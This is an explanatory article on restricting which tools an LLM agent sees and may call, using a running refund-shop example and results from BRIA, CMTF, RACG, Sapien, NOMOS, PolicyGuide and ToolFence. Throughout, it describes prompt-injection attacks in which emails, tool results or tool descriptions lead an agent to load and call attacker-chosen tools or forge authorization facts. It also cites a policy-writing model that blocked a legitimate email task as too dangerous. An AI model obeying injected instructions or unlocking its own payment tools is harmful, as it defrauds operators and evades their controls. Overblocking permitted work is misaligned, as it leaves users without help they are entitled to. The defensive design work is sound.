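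Some tools are hard to find at the start because the request contains no hint of them. Mazhar, Maekawa and Bhutani (2026), in *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively*, describe a retail task in which the agent gets a shipment number and must find out when a refund was completed. The agent has to go from the shipment to the order, then to the return request, the internal review, the finance department's refund and finally its completion time. Each step needs its own tool, and the later tools resemble the original request less and less.

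The BRIA method retrieves tools again whenever the agent finds that it lacks a capability. The agent states its goal, the inputs it has, the output it needs and the domain. In the refund task, it might ask for a tool that takes a return review number and gives the refund number. Software turns this description into a query and searches the same index. If the agent repeats a query, it gets the next-best tools it has not seen. When several sources look equally suitable, BRIA investigates each in a separate branch with read-only tools, and the agent keeps only the results it considers useful.

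The researchers combined two benchmarks into a catalogue of 1,897 tools. They tested three models released in 2026 on 75 tasks from PlanBench-XL, whose retail tasks need at least five tool calls.

| Tools given to the agent | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 best matches, chosen once | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The 250 best matches, chosen once | 8.0% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
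| The 500 best matches, chosen once | 18.7% | 30.7% | 22.7% |
| BRIA, 50 at a time as needed | 22.7% | 37.3% | 38.7% |
| Only the correct tools | 76.0% | 100% | 100% |

The agent never had a complete chain of tools for any task when it was given only the 50 best matches. Giving it 500 tools helped, but BRIA did better and used fewer input tokens. Most of BRIA's remaining failures were also retrieval failures. With GPT-6 Luna, BRIA found a complete chain for only 83 of the full set of 327 tasks. When it did, the agent answered correctly 81.9% of the time, compared with 53.3% for an agent that had a complete chain among 500 tools.

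MCP-Zero, a simpler method that also retrieves repeatedly, matched BRIA with Gemini 3.8 Flash and scored somewhat lower with the other two models, while using more than twice as many input tokens. Repeated retrieval therefore explains much of BRIA's lead over one-time retrieval on these tasks. The second benchmark, MCP-Atlas, uses real servers and shorter chains. There, agents given only the 50 best matches scored between 48 and 64 out of 100, and BRIA scored between 62 and 90.

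### Choosing how many tools to show

Retrieving more tools (a larger k) raises recall but uses more tokens. At roughly 200 tokens per description, 10 tools take up about 2,000 tokens and 100 tools about 20,000, and the program sends them again at every step unless they are cached. The effect of k on accuracy is harder to establish.

In *The 99% Success Paradox*, Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran their experiment with documents instead of tools. They gave a model 10 or 100 retrieved newsgroup posts and asked it multiple-choice questions about which newsgroup a text came from. They used two retrievers, BM25 and the neural model SPLADE.

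| Retriever | At least one relevant post, k = 10 | The same, k = 100 | Model's accuracy, k = 10 | Model's accuracy, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 94% | 100% | 66% | 50% |
| SPLADE | 95% | 100% | 68% | 58% |

Retrieval looked perfect at k = 100, but the model answered less accurately and used ten times as many tokens. Each accuracy figure comes from only 50 questions, so the drops amount to eight and five questions.

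The perfect score means little because chance would have achieved almost the same. About 572 of the 11,314 posts counted as relevant to a given question, and 100 posts picked at random would include at least one of them about 99% of the time. Repantis and colleagues therefore correct for chance with a measure called bits over random:

bits over random = log2(observed success / success of random selection)

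A score of zero means the retriever does no better than chance, and each additional bit means a doubling relative to chance. If 4 of 58 tools suit the task, a perfect retriever scores 1.7 bits when it shows 5 tools, 0.3 bits when it shows 20, and zero when it shows all 58.

This calculation measures how much the shortlist has narrowed the choice, not how often the model will choose correctly. Showing all the tools always scores zero, however capable the model is. The score also depends on how success is defined. In the refund example, 8 tools drawn at random from 40 would include at least one of the five required tools 69% of the time, so success by that standard is almost no evidence of good retrieval. They would include all five about once in 11,750 draws. For tasks that need several tools, an operator should therefore apply the correction with success defined as retrieving the complete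 set.

In a companion study, *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to read the ranked list of tools from the top and decide after each one whether to stop. The reward was the number of bits by which a success exceeded chance, so it was larger when the right tool was in a short list than in a long one. On a set of 370 functions ranked by BM25, the program showed 7.4 tools on average and included the right one 90.3% of the time, compared with 90.8% for always showing 50 tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 93.1% of the time from lists of variable length and 87.1% from lists of five.

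Other results in the same study favour a fixed length. When an embedding model replaced BM25, the program stopped after 1.4 tools on average and included the right one only 85.0% of the time, while a fixed list of five included it 97.5% of the time. On ToolBench, a fixed list of five also did slightly better overall, 64.7% against 61.9%, though it missed every tool that ranked sixth or lower. Every task in these tests had a single correct tool, so the results don't show how long a list must be to include all the tools for a task that needs five.

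The drop in accuracy on newsgroup posts may not fully carry over to tools. Posts are long and noisy, and the model had to use their content as evidence, whereas a model choosing a tool can ignore any description that plainly doesn't fit. But Repantis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models called functions less accurately as catalogues grew or as researchers added similar tools. The second effect suggests that similarity between tools matters as well as their number. For example, a model may pick a weather tool from a hundred unrelated tools more reliably than it picks the right one of two calendar tools in a list of five.

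An operator can choose k for a particular agent by testing several values on a sample of past requests. The operator notes which tools each request needed, then measures complete-set recall, finished tasks and tokens at each k. The best k is the smallest one beyond which the number of finished tasks stops increasing. The sample should include requests where an essential tool ranks low, as verify_customer does in the refund example.

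### A relevant tool may still be forbidden

The similarity formula doesn't account for permission. In the shop example, if a fraudster and an honest customer send the same message about a broken kettle, issue_refund ranks first for both. Showing the tool before someone has authorized the refund is unauthorized exposure. A better retriever doesn't reduce this exposure and may increase it, because it will miss the refund tool less often.

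NanoGPT sells access to other companies' models. According to its *Hosted tool search* documentation, the search finds definitions but does not grant permission to use a function or bypass an approval. The developer's request is supposed to contain only functions that the caller is already authorized to use, so somebody has to check permissions before the search begins.

Retrieval hides many irrelevant tools, but with a fixed k it always returns k tools, even when fewer are relevant. If a customer asks about opening hours and only one tool is relevant, the software still shows the eight nearest, which may include issue_refund. A minimum similarity score would let the software show fewer than eight. However, the minimum would have to be low enough to admit verify_customer, which scores only 0.38 for the refund, and a threshold that low will also admit some tools the task doesn't need.

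A search can also load tools in groups. OpenAI's hosted search can load a whole namespace, and in Anthropic's system, a search that finds one of the toolsets for operating a computer or a browser loads every enabled tool in it. If an operator groups tools by subject, a search for an order lookup tool may therefore also load a refund tool. Putting tools that read data and tools that change it in separate groups avoids this.

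An attacker may write the text that drives retrieval. In the shop, the customer writes the request and may want a refund that isn't due, and any request that mentions refunds brings up the refund tool. People who can add tools to a catalogue can also write descriptions that steer retrieval towards those tools, so operators should index only definitions from sources they trust.

### Loading tools after reading untrusted content

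Retrieval protects against prompt injection only if the tools are fixed before the agent reads untrusted text. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarize an email from a stranger. If the software chooses the tools from the employee's request, before the agent opens the email, and allows no further loading, the email can't influence the choice. The tool filter in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, works in this order. If the agent can load more tools after reading the email, an instruction in the email may lead it to load and call the tool the attacker wants.

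In the design that Fokou (2026) presents in *Parallax*, the agent at first sees one tool, load_tools, and a list of tool groups with short descriptions. It then loads the groups it considers necessary for the task. Fokou argues that an attacker who takes over the agent can abuse only the tools loaded for the current turn, and has no way to act if the agent has loaded none, as when it only writes a summary.

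This is true at the moment of the takeover but may not be one step later. Every call to the model in Fokou's implementation includes load_tools, and the model decides which groups to load. Fokou assumes that an attacker may control the agent at any time, and a compromised agent could request the email group as easily as an uncompromised one. Unless the software refuses that request, starting with no tools only adds a step to the attack.

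In addition to loading tools with load_tools, Parallax runs the agent in a process that can't execute tools, and a separate process called Shield checks every proposed action before it happens. In Fokou's tests, Parallax's default configuration blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks. The tests sent harmful tool calls directly to the boundary between the two processes, as if the attacker already controlled the agent, so they measure the checks at execution and don't show whether load_tools prevented anything.

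An operator who forbids the agent from loading more tools during a task also gives up some legitimate work. In the chain from shipment to refund in BRIA's tests, for example, the result of each tool shows the agent which one it needs next. Those results may contain text that a customer or supplier wrote. An attacker could therefore exploit the same feature that lets BRIA succeed on such tasks, the ability to load tools after reading new content.

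As a compromise, the software could let an agent that has read untrusted text load more tools that read data, but not tools that pay, send or delete. Read-only tools can still do harm, since they can put private data into the context of an agent that still has a way to send it out. The rule would not have affected BRIA's tested tasks on MCP-Atlas, because all of them used read-only tools. It fits naturally in client-run search, where the operator's program already decides which definitions to return.

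Loaded tools also tend to stay loaded. With both vendors' tool search, once the model has found a tool, it can use it in later turns without searching again, so the visible set grows as a conversation continues. In the shop, a customer might receive a refund, ask about something else and then paste in a long text from another website. The agent would read that text with issue_refund still loaded. OpenAI lets developers remove a loaded tool from the record of the search, but this invalidates the cached prompt from that point on. An operator who wants risky tools to disappear after use therefore has to either pay for some repeated tokens or leave the tools' definitions in place and have the dispatcher refuse the calls.

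## Computing which tools are admissible from state and policy

State-conditioned restriction requires a record of the facts established so far and a description of each tool that lists the facts it depends on. The software compares the two before every step. This lets it check whether the shop has verified the customer or approved the amount, which a relevance score can't establish.

### Tool contracts

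Babu and Iyer describe each tool by a contract that lists its required facts R, which the software must have before the call, and its produced facts E, which the call adds to the state. The contract can also give a cost and a risk level. Iyer and Babu add authorization facts α, which must be in the state before the software shows a tool that can do harm. The scheme comes from classical planning, where the STRIPS program of 1971 described actions by their conditions and effects.

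Iyer and Babu use three risk levels. Tools that only read data are low-risk, and tools that make reversible changes are medium-risk. A tool is high-risk if it transfers money or if its effects are irreversible or visible to outsiders. When the two annotators disagreed about a tool, Iyer and Babu used the higher level, because a label that is too high only adds a check.

These are invented contracts for the eight tools that retrieval selected in the shop.

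| Tool | Required facts R | Produced facts E | Risk | Authorization facts α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| find_order | order_number | order_details | Low | None |
| verify_customer | order_number | customer_verified | Low | None |
| check_refund_policy | order_number | within_30_days | Low | None |
| request_approval | order_details, within_30_days | amount_approved | Medium | customer_verified |
| issue_refund | order_details | refund_paid | High | customer_verified, within_30_days, amount_approved |
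| send_message | order_details | message_sent | High | customer_verified |
| cancel_order | order_details | order_cancelled | High | cancellation_confirmed |
| update_address | order_details, new_address | address_changed | Medium | customer_verified |

If s is the set of facts in the current state, a risky tool is admissible only if

R ⊆ s and α ⊆ s

The symbol ⊆ means every fact in the set on the left is also in s. For low-risk tools α is empty, so only R matters. When the customer first writes, s contains only order_number, and the rule admits find_order, verify_customer and check_refund_policy.

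Babu and Iyer's filter checks whether a fact is in the state, but not its value. A fact named delivery_date would be in the state whether the kettle arrived yesterday or three years ago. The shop therefore needs a fact such as within_30_days, and check_refund_policy must add it only if the kettle was delivered within the last 30 days. The published method adds all of E after every successful call, which works for simulated tools with fixed outputs but not for a check that a customer can fail. It also never removes a fact, so the ten-minute limit on approvals needs a separate mechanism.

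### Relevant, executable, on a path and authorized

A tool can suit the request and still be wrong for the current step. Suppose the shop's agent has the goal refund_paid and has just called find_order, so the state s contains order_number and order_details.

| Test | Condition | Tool that passes this test but fails the next | Reason it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The description matches the request | request_approval | It needs within_30_days |
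| Executable | R ⊆ s | cancel_order | Cancelling doesn't lead to a refund |
| On a path to the goal | The tool can run now and starts a sequence of calls that produces the goal | issue_refund | All three authorization facts are missing |
| Authorized | α ⊆ s | | |

At the previous step, find_order passed all four tests. A filter that checked only whether tools can run would now show cancel_order to an agent handling a refund. If it also checked for a path to the goal, it would still show issue_refund before anyone had verified the customer.

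### Finding the shortest path to the goal

Babu and Iyer's method, Causal Minimal Tool Filtering (CMTF), searches for a shortest sequence of tool calls from the current state s to the goal g and shows the model only the first tool in that sequence. The goal is a set of facts, and the task is complete when g ⊆ s. The search has five steps.

1. If s already contains g, show no tool.
2. Otherwise, put s in a queue, together with an empty list of tools.
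3. Take the first state from the queue. If it contains g, stop the search, because the list stored with that state is a shortest path.
4. If it doesn't contain g, find every tool whose required facts are in that state. For each one, add its produced facts to make a new state. Unless the search has already reached that state, put it at the end of the queue with the tool added to its list.
5. Return to step 3 until the search finds a path or the queue is empty. Show the first tool on the path.

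After the model calls a tool, the software adds the new facts to s and searches again. The queue guarantees a shortest path because the search examines every state one call away before any state two calls away.

Babu and Iyer work through the request "Move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM". The initial state contains date, event_description and new_time, and the goal is event_updated. The tool update_event produces event_updated but requires event_id, which the initial state lacks. The tool search_events can run immediately and produces event_id, so the shortest path is search_events → update_event.

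At first the model sees only search_events. Once that call returns the event's identifier, the model sees only update_event. It never sees create_event or delete_event, which also concern calendars, because they aren't on the shortest path. The model still writes the arguments, so it could call update_event with the wrong new time.

With only one tool visible, the agent has no alternative if that tool fails. Babu and Iyer suggest adding diagnostic or fallback tools when a call fails or the state is uncertain. If the search finds no path, they suggest asking the user for clarification or retrieving tools by relevance. An operator who chooses retrieval should still apply the authorization test to the results, or the fallback could show the agent a tool that the rule withholds.

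### Adding risk and authorization

In the shop, CMTF would show issue_refund immediately after find_order, since a single call then reaches the goal. Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), Iyer and Babu's extension of CMTF, adds a penalty for risky tools to the search and an authorization check after it. It looks for the path with the lowest score:

score(path) = sum of tool costs + λ × sum of risk penalties

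The penalty is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for a medium-risk tool and 4 for a high-risk tool. In the experiments, each tool call adds 1 to the first sum, so that sum is the number of calls. The operator chooses λ, and a higher value can make the search take a longer path to avoid a risky tool. With λ = 0, the search is the same as in CMTF.

As an illustration, suppose a customer wants a copy of an invoice. The agent could email it in one high-risk call, for a score of 1 + 4λ. It could also verify the customer, fetch the invoice and display it in the chat, which takes three low-risk calls and scores 3. The scores are equal when 1 + 4λ = 3, so the threshold λ† is 0.5. At λ = 0.25 the email scores 2 and wins, but at λ = 2 it scores 9 and loses. For a safe path and a path with one high-risk tool, the general formula is

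λ† = (calls on the safe path − calls on the risky path) / 4

The longest tasks in Iyer and Babu's benchmark take six calls, so the worst case is a choice between six safe calls and one risky call. The threshold for λ is then (6 − 1)/4 = 1.25. Both paths score 6 at that value, so λ has to be higher to favor the safe path. Iyer and Babu use 2 by default.

The penalty doesn't help when every path ends in the same risky tool. In the shop, going straight from find_order to issue_refund scores 2 + 4λ. The route with all the checks takes five calls and includes the medium-risk request_approval, so it scores 5 + 5λ. The direct route wins at every λ, and raising λ widens the gap.

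RACG therefore checks authorization after choosing a path. It removes the path's first tool if that tool is risky and any of its authorization facts are missing. If no tool is left to show, it shows the lowest-risk tool that can establish one of the missing facts, and breaks ties by cost and then by name. In the refund example, the steps are as follows.

| Step | Fact added before this step | First tool on the lowest-scoring path | Tool shown to the model |
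|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | order_number | find_order | find_order |
| 2 | order_details | issue_refund, with three authorizations missing | check_refund_policy |
| 3 | within_30_days | issue_refund, with two missing | verify_customer |
| 4 | customer_verified | issue_refund, with one missing | request_approval |
| 5 | amount_approved | issue_refund | issue_refund |

If no trusted tool can produce a missing authorization, RACG fails closed. It shows no risky tool and reports what is missing so that a person can intervene. But the algorithm does not account for a tool running without producing the expected fact. If the manager rejects the refund, amount_approved stays absent and RACG shows request_approval again. The operator needs to limit attempts or record the refusal as a reason to stop.

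At λ = 0.5, RACG failed half of the benchmark tasks that required an authorization, whereas at λ = 2 it failed none. Iyer and Babu explain that the lower penalty was too small to favour the longer, authorized route. This explanation is incomplete, because the fallback should have led the agent along that route anyway. An operator can avoid the problem by making the search treat authorization facts as required. The shortest path to a refund then includes every check, and λ matters only when there are different ways to reach the goal.

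### Tools for each stage or step of a plan

A state machine is easier to write than a set of contracts. It divides the task into named stages, each with its own tools and a condition for moving on. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, mention two earlier systems of this kind. StateFlow attaches prompts and tool calls to each state, and SOP-Agent turns a company's standard procedure into a decision graph that restricts what the agent may do at each point. The shop could use these stages:

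| Stage | Tools | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | find_order, verify_customer | The order exists and belongs to the customer |
| Check | check_refund_policy | The delivery was at most 30 days ago |
| Approve | request_approval | A manager approves the amount |
| Pay | issue_refund | The payment system confirms the refund |
| Close | send_message | The message has gone out |

A manager can check this table without knowing anything about search algorithms. But it imposes an order even where none is necessary, since the agent could just as well check the delivery date before verifying the customer. To allow three independent checks in any order, the machine needs 8 stages, one for each combination of completed checks. For ten checks, it needs 1,024. Contracts need only one fact per check. Whichever stages the operator chooses, the software has to decide when a condition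 is met, because a model that could declare the approval stage finished could give itself access to issue_refund.

The stages can also come from a plan that a model writes for each task. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, recommend a planner that lists the steps and an executor that receives only the tools for the current step. In their example, the plan is to calculate a total cost and then email the result. While the executor is calculating, it has no email tool, so an injected instruction can't make it send an email.

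Because the planner finishes before the agent reads any external content, hostile text can corrupt the data passed between steps but can't add a step. But a fixed plan fails when a tool returns something unexpected. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend planning again in that case, though a planner that reads the unexpected result may also read an attacker's instructions. Their guide describes a partial solution that uses a separate model without privileges to read the untrusted text and pass on only data in a strict format.

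Like retrieval, planning follows the request even if the customer isn't entitled to a refund, so the shop still has to check authorization before paying.

### Policies over the history of calls

A rule may also need to compare a call's arguments with the results of earlier calls. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an assistant to refund the person who sent them money last week. An allowlist, which names the permitted tools, would have to include list_transactions and send_money, and would then permit a payment of any amount to anyone. A fixed limit on the recipient wouldn't work either, because the agent learns who the recipient is only when it reads the transactions.

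Their system, Sapien, describes permitted sequences of calls with an extended form of regular expressions. A dot means "then", a plus sign means "or", and an asterisk allows any number of repetitions. Two vertical bars let the agent interleave the steps of separate subtasks. A policy can also store a call and its result under a name and test later arguments against them. A policy for the refund could look like this:

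```
list_transactions@past .
send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(was_sender),
           amount=PREDICATE(was_amount))
```

The name `past` refers to the stored transactions. The predicates are short Python functions that look for the proposed recipient and amount among last week's payments. The agent has to read the transactions before it can pay, and it can pay only once because `send_money` appears once. Each function checks only one argument, so if two people sent money last week, the policy would still accept one person's account with the other's amount.

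A language model writes the policy from the user's request and the tool documentation, before the agent reads anything else. Sapien then turns the policy into an automaton, a set of positions connected by permitted calls, and tracks every position the agent could have reached. For example, if the user wants the agent to forward an invoice and answer a question from Bob, a search of the inbox could belong to either subtask, so Sapien keeps both positions until a later call rules one out. If none of the remaining positions permits a call, Sapien denies it and reports to the agent which condition failed.

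Some requests, such as one to do everything on an online to-do list, don't contain enough information for a complete policy. Sapien first permits only the call that fetches the list, then generates the remaining rules from its contents. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore influence those rules. For conditions that code can't check, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document, a predicate can call another model for a yes-or-no answer.

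Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with four models. On AgentDojo's 97 short tasks, agents completed one to five fewer tasks than without a policy. They also used Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks and more than 600 tools. In 80 runs on a sample of its tasks, agents succeeded 43 times with Sapien and 45 times without it.

To measure protection, the researchers assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and checked whether any permitted sequence of calls would achieve the attacker's goal. Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 83–87% for allowlists written for each task. On Toolathlon, where the attacks used tools that the tasks themselves needed, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks, while allowlists ruled out 32.4%. Most of the remaining attacks put harmful content into a permitted file or message.

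The more detailed policy could also permit legitimate work that an allowlist prevented. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list sent by email, and one item required a reply. The model writing the allowlist withheld send_email as too dangerous, so the task failed. Sapien allowed the agent to send email only after it had read the list, and only to the original sender.

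Sapien's main practical drawback is the time it adds. A Toolathlon task took 679 seconds on average, compared with 548 without a policy, and writing the policy took about a fifth of the total. On AgentDojo's short tasks, writing the policy took about two-thirds of the time. Sapien also can't make a vague request precise. If the user asks the agent to reply to Bob and the inbox contains messages from two Bobs, the policy permits a reply to either.

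Sapien derives the agent's authority from the user's request, which suits a personal assistant acting on its owner's accounts. In the shop, the request comes from a customer, so the shop has to set the rules.

### Compiling rules from a written policy

Babu and Iyer suggest that operators write contracts by hand for safety-critical tools and derive others from documentation or past runs. Many companies also have a written policy that a model could translate into rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tried this with τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service agents that must follow a company's policy. They found that software could not safely enforce many of the rules as the model wrote them.

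The NOMOS compiler splits the policy into clauses and asks a model to express each clause as a condition for blocking certain tools. The model must choose from a fixed vocabulary of conditions that people prepared in advance, with 34 across three domains. The model translates the policy five times, and NOMOS keeps only the rules that appear in at least three translations. At runtime, ordinary code enforces the rules without calling a model.

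A rule can be a precondition, which blocks a tool until a condition holds, or a prohibition, which blocks it while a condition holds. When a fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call but a prohibition lets it through, so NOMOS prefers preconditions for confirmations and authorizations.

Before enforcing any rules, NOMOS checks each candidate rule against the tool schemas and two small tables. One table lists the tools that can satisfy each condition, and the other lists the arguments that each condition reads. These checks repaired or rejected 36.7% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13.2% of those for the retailer.

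| Defect in the candidate rule | Airline, of 79 | Retailer, of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| It blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| It requires confirmation for tools that only read | 5 | 0 |
| It reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the domain can satisfy it | 5 | 0 |
| It covers every tool and NOMOS can't narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 7 |

The retailer's policy requires agents to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so no conversation could have continued past that point. NOMOS repaired the rule by exempting those two tools. After it also removed unstable rules and merged duplicates, 10 rules remained for the airline and 5 for the retailer. A larger model made similar mistakes, so the checks are still needed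 even with a better translator.

The checks can't detect a rule that works as written but misstates the policy. A telecom policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are appropriate. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rules over recordings of successful conversations, in which the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

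With the rules in place, the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. Yu and colleagues measured this with a separate set of hand-written rules rather than NOMOS's own. Part of the airline's improvement came from the agent making fewer data-changing calls, 116 instead of 353. For the retailer, the number of calls hardly changed, and about half of the remaining violations involved two policy clauses that NOMOS had never turned into rules.

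A strict rule can also block most legitimate work. Yu and colleagues wrote their own policy for AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, and one compiled rule blocked changes to any target the user hadn't named. Correcting a defect in this rule reduced the attacks that succeeded through a tool call from 15 of 105 to none, but also reduced task success without an attack from 57.1% to 14.3%. Many of the tasks required the agent to find a name or address by reading messages, and the rule treated those targets the same way as an attacker's.

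### A model that judges prerequisites

NOMOS acts only when the agent proposes a tool call, but a telecom agent can break the procedure earlier, for example by telling a customer to change a setting before diagnosing the fault. Kang and colleagues found that 54.0% of the requirements in the telecom policy concerned the order of such steps, compared with less than 5% in the airline and retail policies.

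PolicyGuide uses a model to turn the policy into a graph of steps before deployment. Each step has a condition that the conversation or a tool result must satisfy. After every customer message, a second model reads the conversation, starts from the last recorded position in the graph and moves forward to the first unmet condition. It then gives the agent an instruction for that step. Ordinary code stores the position and tracks which data-changing tools are authorized.

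This tracking seems to matter more than access to the graph. When Kang and colleagues put the graph in the agent's own prompt and removed the second model, the share of the 40 retail tasks the agent completed in all four attempts fell from 57.5% to 35.0%. The full system raised it to 72.5%.

The table below shows results for this measure from NOMOS and PolicyGuide on τ²-bench's larger task sets. The agents used different models, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

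| System | Agent's model | Domain | All four attempts succeed, without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | Gemma 4 26B | Airline | 21.2% | 34.4% |
| NOMOS | Gemma 4 26B | Retail | 24.6% | 22.8% |
| PolicyGuide | GPT-5.4 | Airline | 46.0% | 62.0% |
| PolicyGuide | GPT-5.4 | Retail | 59.6% | 61.4% |
| PolicyGuide | GPT-5.4 | Telecom | 19.3% | 61.4% |

Neither system's change on the retail tasks was statistically significant. PolicyGuide's largest gain was in telecom, where the order of steps matters most.

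PolicyGuide is better at guiding a careless agent than at stopping a compromised one. It intercepts only the first unauthorized change after each customer message, so an agent that ignores the correction and immediately repeats the call will succeed. It also lets the agent continue if the second model fails to respond properly, whereas RACG withholds risky tools when it can't establish an authorization. PolicyGuide costs about $0.40 per conversation, while a decision by NOMOS takes microseconds and needs no model. An operator could use PolicyGuide to keep the conversation in order and fixed rules to control payments.

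### Keeping contracts and state accurate

All these methods depend on descriptions that someone has to write and maintain. If the shop left amount_approved out of issue_refund's contract, the software would pay refunds without a manager's approval and record each one as compliant. If the shop left within_30_days out of the facts that check_refund_policy produces, the agent could never obtain an approval, and every refund would fail. The operator needs to review a contract whenever the tool it describes changes.

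CMTF's search can help find such errors before deployment. The operator runs it from the initial state of each supported task, treating authorizations as required facts. If it finds no path, a contract is missing something or several rules block one another. NOMOS can miss rules that block one another because it checks for deadlocks one rule at a time. Replaying recorded conversations, as Yu and colleagues did, can then reveal rules that allow a path but have the wrong meaning.

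The state must also match the outside world. Babu and Iyer gave their agents an accurate state at every step and used simulated tools with predictable outputs. Real tools can time out or return partial results. If the shop's payment system times out after sending the money, software that treats refund_paid as absent will show the agent issue_refund again, and the customer may receive two refunds. The shop should record the outcome as unknown and have the agent look up the payment before retrying the refund.

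Contracts work best for tools with a narrow purpose. The effect of issue_refund is clear from its name and arguments, but a tool that runs any Python program could produce almost any fact. Tiffany and colleagues disabled such a tool in their Toolathlon tests because checking its arguments would require analysing whole programs. Risk levels for individual tools also do not cover harmful combinations of tools.

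The search for a path also needs a goal, which someone has to derive from the request. This is easy when a customer asks for a refund on a specific order. It is harder when a customer asks the shop to "sort this out", since a refund, a replacement or an apology might satisfy them, and a request to organize an inbox has no clear end state. Babu and Iyer acknowledge that their method suits tasks with identifiable steps better than open-ended ones.

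The admissibility rule can be applied without a goal. For an open-ended request, the shop can skip the path search and still withhold issue_refund until the state contains its required and authorization facts. Without the search, the agent sees more tools at each step and has more chances to pick the wrong one. In Babu and Iyer's tests, agents completed 65% of tasks when they saw every executable tool, compared with 99% under CMTF.

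## Deciding what counts as evidence and who can authorize

A state rule is only as reliable as the facts it checks. In the example shop, anyone who can write amount_approved and the other authorization facts into the state can unlock issue_refund. The operator therefore has to decide which software may set each authorization fact and on what evidence.

### Who may set an authorization fact

Iyer and Babu add a provenance constraint to RACG, their gating method. They divide tools into trusted producers and content producers. Trusted producers are steps in which the user confirms something, tools that verify a fact, and checks that the system runs itself. Content producers copy or summarize outside text, which an attacker may have written. Only a trusted producer may set an authorization fact. In the notation of the tool contracts, this means

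E(c) ∩ α(t) = ∅ for every content producer c and every tool t

where E(c) is the set of facts that c produces and α(t) is the set of authorization facts that t needs. An auditor can check this from the contracts alone, without running the agent.

Iyer and Babu also tested what happens when the constraint fails. They ran 240 attacks on a simulated agent that obeys every injected instruction if the tool is visible. No attack succeeded while the constraint held. When the injected text could also write the missing authorization fact into the state, 25% succeeded, the same share as under CMTF, which has no authorization check.

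The other 75% of attacks still failed because the path search hid the attacker's tool from the agent. That share depends on the benchmark, where 20 of the 80 tasks offer a risky shortcut. An agent that handles refunds all day would probably do worse, because issue_refund is on the path of every refund task.

### A tool that reads email and confirms recipients

The benchmark's contracts are hard to reconcile with the constraint. Its attacks arrive in the bodies of emails and files, so read_email looks like a content producer. Yet read_email is one of two tools that can establish recipient_confirmed, which send_email requires, and the only tool listed as establishing deletion_approved, which delete_email requires.

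Iyer and Babu assume that the mail tool is a trusted producer that sets authorization facts from verified metadata or an explicit action by the user, never from free text. A real mail tool would have to put the message body into the state as untrusted text and get the authorization from somewhere else.

This could work for recipient_confirmed, since the software could take the address from a sender field that the mail server has authenticated. It is harder to justify for deletion_approved, because no metadata in an email shows that the user wants to delete it. That approval has to come from the user rather than from reading the email, so an operator who adopts this design should provide a separate tool for it.

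RACG checks only that the fact recipient_confirmed is present, so even when the confirmation is genuine, the model can put any address into send_email. Iyer and Babu list such wrong arguments among the failures that RACG doesn't prevent. An authorization is safer if it contains the values it covers, in this case the recipient's address.

### The refund: an email and a signed entry

Suppose the customer sends the shop an email with the sentence "The manager approved this." The sentence may be true, and the agent may take it as a reason to look in the approval system. It must not set amount_approved, because anyone could have typed it. The same applies to the model's summary of the email and to any notes field that customers can edit. The shop could assign its facts like this (all entries are invented):

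| Fact | Record that may set it | Text that must not set it |
|---|---|---|
| customer_verified | A successful login at the shop's identity service | A message giving the customer's name |
| within_30_days | The carrier's delivery record | The customer's account of when the parcel came |
| amount_approved | A signed entry in the approval system | An email about the manager's approval |

The signed entry comes about in five steps.

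1. The agent calls request_approval with the order number. The software copies the amount and the original payment method from the order database, so the model can't change them.
2. A manager logs in to the approval system and approves the request.
3. The approval system records the order, the amount, the payment method, the manager and the time. It signs the entry with a private key, and the dispatcher can detect any later change with the matching public key.
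4. When the model calls issue_refund, the dispatcher verifies the signature, checks that this manager may approve this amount, and compares the entry with the call.
5. If everything matches, the dispatcher accepts the approval for that one refund and marks the entry as used.

The gating rule reads amount_approved before the model sees issue_refund, so when the entry first arrives, the software also has to run the checks that don't depend on the call. A separate check determines whether the approval is still recent enough.

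A valid signature proves only that the approval system produced the entry. If the agent's account could also approve requests in that system, an injected instruction could make the agent approve its own refund request, and the signature would still be valid. The account should therefore only be able to create requests.

### ToolFence: a permitted source for each argument

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) checks where every argument of a call came from. In one example, a user asks an agent to pay an amount to the recipient named in a particular bill file. A message from another source then supplies a different account. The tool and the amount stay the same, so an allowlist wouldn't stop the payment to the attacker.

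Before the agent reads any outside content, a separate model turns the request into a list of capabilities. It receives only the user's authenticated request and tool schemas that the operator has reviewed, so a hostile tool description can't add a capability. Each capability names a tool, its effect, the number of permitted calls and a permitted source for each argument:

- An attested argument must equal a value in the user's request or in a trusted record that the software fixed beforehand.
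- A derived argument must appear in a stated field of the output of a stated tool, called in the same session.
- A free argument is one the model may choose, because it carries no authority.

For the bill, the amount is attested and the recipient is derived from the file. Ordinary code then checks every call:

allow = stage is right ∧ tool and effect match ∧ every argument matches its source ∧ calls remaining > 0

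The code reserves one of the permitted calls before the tool runs. If the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays in place, so a payment that timed out can't run a second time by accident.

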